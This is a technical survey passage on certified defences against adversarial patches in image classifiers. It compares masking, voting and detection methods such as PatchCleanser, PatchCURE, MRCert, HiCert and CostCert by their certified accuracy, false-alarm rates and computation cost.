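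Training can make a classifier less sensitive to masks. Training PatchCleanser's networks on pictures with two randomly placed blank squares raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% and ViT-B's from 59.4% to 62.1%. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead trained on masks chosen to do the most damage. Their method finds the mask that increases the classifier's error most, keeps it in place and searches for the worst second mask. This takes 71 trial classifications per picture, instead of the 666 needed to try every pair, and a version that starts with larger masks takes about 26. With ViT-B and 3% patches, certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%.

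### PatchCURE: masking features instead of pixels

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network again for every mask. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *PatchCURE* that many of the strongest defences need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. On one graphics card, they measured 191.7 pictures per second for an undefended ViT-B and 2.1 for PatchCleanser in its most robust setting, a ratio of 91. The original timings gave a ratio of 40 (672.4 milliseconds against 16.7), but they were made one picture at a time, which probably understates the extra computation.

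Using fewer masks saves time but makes each mask larger. With four masks, *PatchCleanser* took 78.8 milliseconds per picture, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3% on a sample of 5,000 pictures. The paper also describes a variant in which masks with different labels compete in pairs, so the second round needs at most one extra pass per mask. This variant has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

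PatchCURE saves computation by applying the masks partway through the network. It runs the early layers once, stores their features and repeats only the later layers for each mask. This would fail in an ordinary vision transformer, because self-attention lets a patch affect every token in the first layer. PatchCURE therefore brings back small receptive fields in the early layers, where tokens exchange information only within fixed groups. A patch changes features only in the groups it touches. PatchCleanser's proof then applies to features instead of pixels, provided that some mask covers every affected group.

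Xiang and colleagues tried three kinds of group: full-height columns 32 pixels wide, full-height columns 16 pixels wide, and 32×32 squares. A 32-pixel patch can touch two of the wide columns, so each mask has to hide a strip 64 pixels wide. It can touch three of the narrow columns, so the strip is 48 pixels wide. With squares, the masks are 64×64 pixels, the same size as PatchCleanser's.

The table shows how many of ViT-B's 12 attention layers PatchCURE restricts. With none restricted, the groups affect only the shape of the masks. Accuracies are percentages for 32×32 patches on ImageNet.

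| Groups | Restricted layers | Clean | Certified | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide columns | 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| Narrow columns | 12 | 76.3 | 47.1 | 182.0 |
| Squares | 12 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 158.1 |
| Wide columns | 9 | 80.0 | 46.2 | 58.4 |
| Wide columns | 6 | 81.8 | 47.4 | 34.4 |
| Wide columns | 0 | 82.2 | 47.8 | 19.7 |
| Narrow columns | 0 | 82.5 | 53.7 | 8.3 |
| Squares | 0 | 82.6 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
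| PatchCleanser | – | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| Undefended ViT-B | – | 83.7 | – | 191.7 |

When all 12 layers are restricted, PatchCURE repeats only an average over the features and one linear layer, so it runs almost as fast as the undefended network. With wide columns, its accuracy is close to that of ECViT, the column-voting defence with 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy. In the same test, ECViT processed 2.25 images per second, and PatchCURE was 84 times as fast.

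Most of the accuracy lost at full speed comes from restricting attention. Before adding masks, Xiang and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 79.4% with wide columns, 77.4% with narrow ones and 72.7% with squares. Restricting attention therefore lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 11.0 points, and masking the features lowered it by only another 1.1 to 1.4.

Removing the restriction from the later layers restores most of this clean accuracy but adds little certified accuracy. With wide columns, going from 12 restricted layers to none raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points and certified accuracy by 3.6. Even without the restriction, two masks can still hide 57% of the picture. Certified accuracy above 60% requires small square masks, which are slow because the whole network has to run for each of the 36.

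Earlier small-receptive-field defences are also fast. In the same test, PatchGuard processed 177 pictures per second and BagCert 181, while de-randomised smoothing with a ResNet processed 1.5. Xiang and colleagues report 0.8 pictures per second for the most robust Smoothed ViT, about the speed of running a full ViT-B 224 times per picture. They apparently did not leave out the blank tokens, although Smoothed ViT saves most of its time by doing so.

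### How much comes from better networks

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% is more than twice PatchGuard's 26.0%, but PatchCleanser also uses a much better network, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has more labelled images than standard ImageNet. The extra data accounts for little of the difference. When Xiang and colleagues used only standard ImageNet, PatchCleanser still had a clean accuracy of 82.5% and a certified accuracy of 61.1%.

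Newer training methods matter more. Xiang and colleagues also built a version of PatchCURE on BagNet, the convolutional network behind PatchGuard, and trained the network with a modern recipe. They list 70.8% clean and 42.2% certified accuracy for BagNet-17, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for PatchGuard with the same receptive field. They may have swapped these figures with those for BagNet-33 (65.4% and 44.1%), because BagNet-33 had 73.0% clean accuracy without a defence, and a fall to 65.4% would be unusually large for masking. Even if they did, BagNet-17 gained almost 11 points of clean accuracy over PatchGuard. PatchGuard's own masking had lowered clean accuracy by only about two points, so most of that gain must come from training.

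The ImageNet comparison by Zhou and colleagues is a fairer test of masking itself. CrossCert's column-voting defence and PatchCURE start from the same pretrained weights, so better pretraining cannot explain the difference between them, though each was fine-tuned separately. PatchCURE, with narrow columns in the first six layers, had 10 points higher clean accuracy than the voting defence and 12 points higher certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches.

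### CertMask and the missing part of its proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to recover the label with a single round of masks. It places the masks so that exactly k of them cover each possible patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the masked copies disagree and some class has exactly k votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the class with the most votes. For ViT-B and 2% patches on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy. That certified accuracy would be 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

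CertMask's proof does not support this figure. Its four theorems concern how many masks are needed to cover every patch location k times, and none shows that the voting rule returns the right label. The rule can fail. Suppose six masks cover a patch on a picture of a dog, and the classifier labels all six masked copies "dog". It also labels a seventh copy "dog", where the mask leaves a thin strip of the patch visible. If it labels all the other copies "cat", no class has exactly six votes, so CertMask returns the most common label, "cat".

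A different voting rule would not solve the problem if all one knows is that the clean picture keeps its label under any one mask. Suppose the six masks that cover one spot give "dog" and all the others give "cat". The picture could show a dog with a patch at that spot, or a cat with a patch somewhere else, designed to make the classifier say "dog" whenever one of those six masks is present. The labels are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them gets one of the two pictures wrong. PatchCleanser's second round tells them apart by adding second masks to each of the six. If the picture shows a dog, the label never changes. If it shows a cat, one of the second masks covers the patch and the label changes to "cat".

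CertMask's certified accuracy probably measures how often the classifier is right under every mask applied on its own. That condition is enough to detect a patch, and Xiang and colleagues list a similar figure, 74.3%, for a ViT defence that only detects patches. CertMask's accuracy also rises as k, the number of masks covering each location, falls. With 3% patches, it was 74.0% for k = 6 and 78.6% for k = 1, although with k = 1 the true label may have only one vote. These figures should not be compared with certified recovery.

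The claimed saving in computation is doubtful too. Lyu and colleagues stress that CertMask's computing time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But CertMask uses many more masks. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks in the main experiments, its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser uses 36 masks in its first round and 666 pairs of masks for certification. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

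### Certifying a picture that already has a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean picture with a known label. For a picture of unknown origin, one can instead check whether every two-masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked picture. Zhou and colleagues prove that an attacked picture always fails this check if the original was certifiable and the patch fools the underlying classifier, because the unmasked picture gets the attacker's label while a copy with the patch covered gets the true one.

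Voting defences can certify such a picture if the original lead in votes was large enough. BagCert and interval bound propagation can also certify it. Restricted designs thus have an advantage that ordinary accuracy figures do not reflect.

MRCert gives masking a similar ability by requiring the label to survive more masks. It first checks whether the unmasked picture's label survives every pair of masks, and if so, returns it. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks one adds, and returns that label. If no such mask exists, it repeats the search with pairs of masks, and as a last resort returns the unmasked label. It issues a certificate in two cases:

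- The unmasked picture's label survives any three masks.
- Some mask gives a label that survives any three further masks.

Either condition guarantees that changing the pixels in any one patch-sized region cannot change the returned label. Removing the attacker's patch is one such change, so MRCert must return the same label for the clean image.

Suppose a clean picture keeps its correct label under any four masks, and an attacker adds a patch that fools the classifier. One mask covers the patch, and adding any three more gives a four-masked copy of the clean picture, which the classifier labels correctly. The attacked picture therefore meets the second condition, and MRCert returns the right label with a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such a clean picture *round-trip certified*, because the defence can certify both it and every patched version of it.

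The table gives their ImageNet results in per cent. Voting is CrossCert's voting defence, and PatchCURE and MRCert share the same network.

| Patch | Defence | Clean | Certified | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | Voting | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16×16 | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| 16×16 | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32×32 | Voting | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32×32 | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
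| 32×32 | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert keeps PatchCURE's clean accuracy but loses 13.9 points of certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches, because the label has to stay the same under three masks instead of two. It certifies slightly fewer pictures than voting, but gives the round-trip guarantee for more of them. On CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224×224, the two methods were almost equal against 32-pixel patches, at 28.2% for MRCert and 28.6% for voting.

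Zhou and colleagues also attacked the shared network on 500 ImageNet pictures with 32-pixel patches, which fooled it every time. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 62.2% of the pictures but certified none, while MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified 24.8%. MRCert is therefore useful mainly where a system can act on the certificate, for instance by asking a person to check uncertified pictures.

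The round-trip figure of 15.6% probably understates what masking can achieve. With narrow columns, each mask hides three of the 14 columns, so four masks can hide all but two. Zhou and colleagues chose this setting because they thought PatchCURE's other settings could not handle two patches. However, Xiang and colleagues had already certified 34.9% of ImageNet pictures against two 32×32 patches, using square groups in all 12 layers. According to Zhou and colleagues, round-trip certification against one patch requires the same condition as PatchCURE's certificate against two, which is that the label must stay the same under any four masks. MRCert's rules on that network should therefore give a round-trip figure close to 34.9%, but clean accuracy would be about 72%, no better than with voting.

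### How long certification takes

MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser and 41 for CrossCert. BagCert needed about seven minutes, though on different hardware.

PatchCleanser needs this computation only once, to measure certified accuracy, and classifies new pictures much faster. A system that uses MRCert's certificates has to do the computation for every picture it receives, so 2.4 seconds would be too slow for video.

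### Larger, wider and multiple patches

As with PatchGuard, the defender has to choose the masks before knowing the patch, and the proof does not apply if the patch is larger than expected. With masks of the right size, *PatchCleanser* certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against 64×64 patches and 20.5% against 112×112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy stayed above 80%.

PatchCleanser can also defend against patches that are not square if its mask set includes other shapes. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture's area. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against squares alone. PatchCURE's column settings are weaker against wide patches, much as column smoothing is. A patch of 128×8 pixels can touch five of the seven wide columns, so two masks could hide the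 whole picture.

To recover from K patches, PatchCleanser treats every combination of K masks as one mask, and the classifier must still predict the correct label under any 2K masks. On the same 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. The attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both cases, but the defender has to hide more of the picture when there are two patches.

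Masking against larger patches may leave nothing to classify. Zhou and colleagues found that their version of PatchCURE could not certify any image against two 48×48 patches. Each patch can touch four of the 14 narrow columns, so four masks are enough to cover the whole image. CrossCert's voting defence also failed. Each patch touches 66 of its 224 voting columns, so the true class would need a lead of more than 264 votes, which is impossible.

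## Weaker guarantees: detecting the patch, or keeping the label in the top k

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is about 22 percentage points below its clean accuracy, because certification requires the classifier to predict the right label under every pair of masks. Certification is easier if the defence may raise an alarm instead of returning the right label, or if the right label only has to be in the top k.

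### Why one mask is enough for an alarm

The simplest detector classifies the image once without a mask and once under each mask in a set, at least one of which covers the patch wherever it lies. It raises an alarm if any of the labels differ.

Suppose a classifier labels a clean picture "dog" under every mask, and an attacker adds a patch that changes the unmasked label to "cat". One of the masks covers the patch. With that mask applied, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so the classifier still labels it "dog". This disagrees with the unmasked label, so the detector raises an alarm, even if the attacker controls all the other labels.

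Recovering the correct label is harder than detecting a patch, because disagreement between the predictions on masked images doesn't show which label is right. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second mask. Every image that meets its two-mask condition also passes the one-mask test.

In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the one-mask test on ImageNet against 32×32 patches. It certified 64.9% of pictures with ViT-B and 69.3% with MAE, a vision transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. They list 74.6% for ViP's detector, which also uses MAE. PatchCleanser certified recovery for 62.1%. The detection results are 3 to 12 points higher, but the networks and their training differ, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much requiring recovery lowers the certified percentage.

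The detector loses more accuracy on clean pictures than PatchCleanser does. It avoids a false alarm on a correctly classified picture only if every masked copy also gets the correct label, which is the same condition as for a certificate. The undefended MAE classified 82.5% of clean pictures correctly, but 16.0% of those triggered a false alarm. The detector gave the right label without an alarm for 69.3% of clean pictures, while PatchCleanser gave the right label for 83.9%.

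PatchGuard++, a detector by Xiang and colleagues, reduces false alarms by ignoring any masked prediction whose confidence is below a threshold. It certifies an image only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above the threshold. Like PatchGuard, it masks the features of a BagNet, so the network runs only once. Minority Reports, an earlier detector from 2020, masks the image itself and needs about 100 times as much computation.

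Lowering PatchGuard++'s threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 raised its certified accuracy against 2% patches on ImageNet from 28.0% to 45.4%. Its clean accuracy, which counts false alarms as errors, fell from 62.9% to 56.1%. PatchGuard, which provides recovery and used a smaller receptive field, reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy. Giving up recovery therefore added about 19 points of certified accuracy at similar clean accuracy, more than it did for vision transformers.

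### ScaleCert keeps only the strongest early features

*ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies one-mask detection to an ordinary ResNet-50, but lets one early layer pass on only its strongest features, which the paper calls superficial important neurons. In about 75% of patched pictures, the strongest early features formed a single cluster, while clean pictures usually had several. Han and colleagues argue that a patch must produce strong features early, or its effect fades in later layers. When they trained patches to keep these features weak, the attack's success rate fell from 85.6% to 7.9%. These results motivate the design, but the certificate does not rely on them.

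ScaleCert works in three steps:

1. At an early layer, add up the feature values at each position, keep the top 10% to 20% of positions and discard the rest.
2. Trace the kept positions back to the pixels that can influence them.
3. Classify the picture under every mask that overlaps those pixels, repeating the selection each time, and compare the labels.

ScaleCert can skip the other masks because they hide only pixels that the network already ignores. It also merges masks that overlap heavily. In one setting for 2% patches, this left 25 masks per picture and took 219 milliseconds, whereas Han and colleagues estimate that Minority Reports would need 36,481 masks and about 49 seconds.

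A picture counts as certified if ScaleCert still predicts the right label under every mask it has to check. ScaleCert should then return the right label or raise an alarm for any patched version of that picture. Against 1% patches on ImageNet, it certified 60.4% of pictures, with a clean accuracy of 62.8%. A patch could trigger an alarm on every one of those certified pictures, so the 60.4% is not a bound on how often ScaleCert gives the right label under attack.

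The theorem behind the certificate is deterministic as stated, because it covers every patch and involves no sampling. But Han and colleagues write that the method may fail on rare examples that violate their assumption, and Zhou and colleagues say the guarantee is not deterministic.

The alarm rule may be a weak point. ScaleCert looks for a 3×3 block of neighbouring masks that all give the same different label. If it finds none, it takes a majority vote, which can treat a disagreement as noise. The proof assumes that nine masks cover the patch, but after merging there may be fewer. Raising an alarm at any disagreement would avoid this problem, but clean accuracy would fall to about the certified 60.4%, since ScaleCert would raise no alarm only on correctly classified pictures that it can certify.

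Han and colleagues compare their 60.4% with 36.3% for PatchGuard++, the best earlier detector they list. This overstates the improvement, because PatchGuard++ had already certified 45.4% of pictures against the larger 2% patches, and those certificates also cover 1% patches. ScaleCert is still well ahead, but the pruning may not be the reason. Against 2% patches, ScaleCert certified 55.4%, while the plain one-mask test certified 55.9% on Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-50. That network was more accurate to begin with, so pruning may help a little, but its clearer benefit is saving computation.

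### HiCert treats low confidence as suspicious

The one-mask test cannot certify a picture if even one mask changes its label. One ImageNet picture labelled "flagpole" shows a flagpole beside a church, and the classifier predicts "church" when a mask covers the flag. An attacker could put a patch over the flag that makes the classifier predict "church" for all the other masked copies too, leaving no disagreement to detect.

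HiCert, Zhou and colleagues' detector, uses the classifier's confidence to certify some of these pictures. It raises an alarm if the classifier gives any masked copy a different label from the unmasked picture, or labels any masked copy with confidence below a threshold τ. It certifies a clean picture if the classifier labels each masked copy either correctly or with confidence below τ.

This works because one of the masks covers the patch, so the attacker cannot change the prediction for that masked copy. If the attack gives the unmasked picture a wrong label, the masked copy has either the true label, which disagrees with the wrong one, or a wrong label with confidence below τ. HiCert raises an alarm in both cases. The flagpole picture fails the test even at τ = 0.9, because the classifier is 96% confident in "church" when the flag is hidden.

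The table gives results, in per cent, for MAE on ImageNet with 32×32 patches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correctly classified clean pictures that trigger an alarm. PatchGuard++ here masks the picture instead of BagNet features.

| Detector | τ | Certified | Clean, correct without alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | 0.8 | 42.4 | 82.0 | 0.7 |
| PatchGuard++ | 0.5 | 61.4 | 77.9 | 5.6 |
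| One-mask test | – | 69.3 | 69.3 | 16.0 |
| HiCert | 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 25.6 |
| HiCert | 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 48.6 |
| HiCert | 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.7 | 83.4 |

If PatchGuard++ and HiCert use the same threshold, then among correctly classified pictures, HiCert certifies exactly those on which PatchGuard++ raises no alert, and raises no alert on exactly those that PatchGuard++ certifies.

With τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies almost every picture that MAE classifies correctly, but nearly half of them trigger an alarm with no patch present. Only 42.4% of all pictures are both certified and free of false alarms. With τ = 1, HiCert would certify every picture by always raising an alarm. Certified accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare detectors unless it is reported with the false-alarm rate.

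Some of the extra alarms are useful because they catch ordinary mistakes. When HiCert raises no alarm on a clean picture at τ = 0.8, its label is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the one-mask test. HiCert also certifies about two thirds of the pictures that MAE misclassifies, which means that any patched version of those pictures with a wrong label will trigger an alarm.

ViP and PatchCensor use a narrower definition, under which the detector only has to detect patches that change the label. Suppose a car misclassifies a cliff warning as a no-limit sign, and the detector raises an alarm. An attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label but suppresses the alarm, and this definition would not count that as a failure. The one-mask test offers little help here, since it could certify only one of the 8,751 ImageNet pictures that MAE misclassified.

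Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors on 500 ImageNet pictures. With 32×32 patches, they got a wrong label past the one-mask test on nearly all the pictures it could not certify. A tighter proof would therefore certify few more pictures, at least for this network.

### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends on what happens next. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver. Zhou and colleagues describe a checkpoint where staff inspect flagged items and let the others through with less scrutiny. At such a checkpoint, even without an attack, staff would have to inspect about one in six correctly recognised items with the one-mask test, and almost one in two with HiCert at τ = 0.8.

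An attacker who only wants to stop the system can do so by triggering an alarm. A patch can do this by changing the label under a single mask, and a detection certificate does not limit how often this happens. A sticker that makes every passing car hand control back to its driver could be a successful attack. On an image with a recovery certificate, the system would still return the correct label despite the sticker.

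Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several photographs of the same object, which could reduce false alarms because the system often warns about one picture but not a similar one. But if the system accepts any photograph that raises no warning, the attacker gets several chances to have a wrong label accepted on an uncertified photograph. A patch that triggers the alarm every time would still stop the system from accepting any photograph.

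### Keeping the right label in the top five

A top-k certificate guarantees that the right label stays among the k highest-ranked labels. Xiang and colleagues report that PatchGuard's certified accuracy against 1% patches on ImageNet rises from 32.3% for the top label to 54.8% for the top five. Clean accuracy rises by about as much, from 55.1% to 77.0%, so most of the gain comes from the task being easier.

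Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard obtain their top-k certificates by comparing the true class with one rival at a time. They count the rivals that could catch up with it, and certify the picture if there are fewer than k. Each comparison assumes that the attacker gives all the votes under its control to that one rival, so with several rivals the analysis lets the attacker use the same votes more than once.

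*CostCert* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, removes this double counting for defences that take a vote over partial views. In their example, a picture has 17 views, of which nine vote for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch touches three of the panda views, which leaves panda with six safe votes. Three extra votes would take either dog or cat to seven, so checking each rival separately cannot rule out panda falling to third place. But raising both rivals to six would take four votes and the attacker has only three, so panda stays in the top two.

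For a general test, let v be the true class's votes from views that the patch does not touch, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the rivals' votes from the same views, in descending order. To push the true class out of the top k, the attacker must bring at least k rivals level with it. This takes at least

C = max(0, v − u₁) + … + max(0, v − uₖ)

votes. If C is greater than the number of views a patch can touch, for every patch location, the right label stays in the top k. When k is 1, this is the same as BagCert's location-by-location test, so CostCert brings no improvement there.

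The next table compares the analyses on ImageNet with the same ViT and 19-pixel columns. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Analysis | Top 1, 1% patch | Top 5, 1% patch | Top 1, 3% patch | Top 5, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival at a time | 70.3 / 46.1 | 87.7 / 58.5 | 70.3 / 37.0 | 87.7 / 47.2 |
| PatchGuard | 69.4 / 48.1 | 86.0 / 66.5 | 68.5 / 40.0 | 84.4 / 58.3 |
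| CostCert | 70.3 / 46.1 | 87.7 / 69.6 | 70.3 / 37.0 | 87.7 / 64.0 |

For patches covering 1% of the image, replacing BagNet with smoothed ViT views raised PatchGuard's certified top-five accuracy from 54.8% to 66.5%. CostCert added another three points.

The difference is much larger for big patches. A 96×96 patch covers 18% of the image and touches 114 of the 224 columns, so even if every column votes for the right class, the patch can change all but 110 votes. If the 999 rival classes are considered one at a time, each could receive 114 votes and overtake the right class. But 114 votes are enough to bring only one rival up to 110, so the right label must stay in the top two. CostCert certified this top-two guarantee for all 2,365 ImageNet images with unanimous votes. At this patch size, PatchGuard's certified accuracy for the top five and top ten was zero, while CostCert's was between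 29.9% and 57.3%, depending on the dataset and on k.

When patches are small, PatchCleanser's masking gives a stricter guarantee than CostCert for almost as many pictures. Against 2% patches, CostCert certified that the right label stays in the top five for 66.4% of ImageNet pictures, while PatchCleanser certified the top label itself for 62.1%. According to Zhou and colleagues, PatchCleanser's proof does not extend to top-k lists because it requires the masked copies to agree on a single label. Unlike PatchCleanser, CostCert does not require the defender to know the patch size when classifying a picture.

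Zhou and colleagues have in mind apps that find a product or identify a medicinal herb from a photograph and suggest several matches. A top-five certificate guarantees that the right herb stays on the list, but it does not restrict the order or the other four entries, so a patch could still put a poisonous herb first. The guarantee helps a user who can recognise the right entry among the five, but it is of little use to a car that has to act on a single label.
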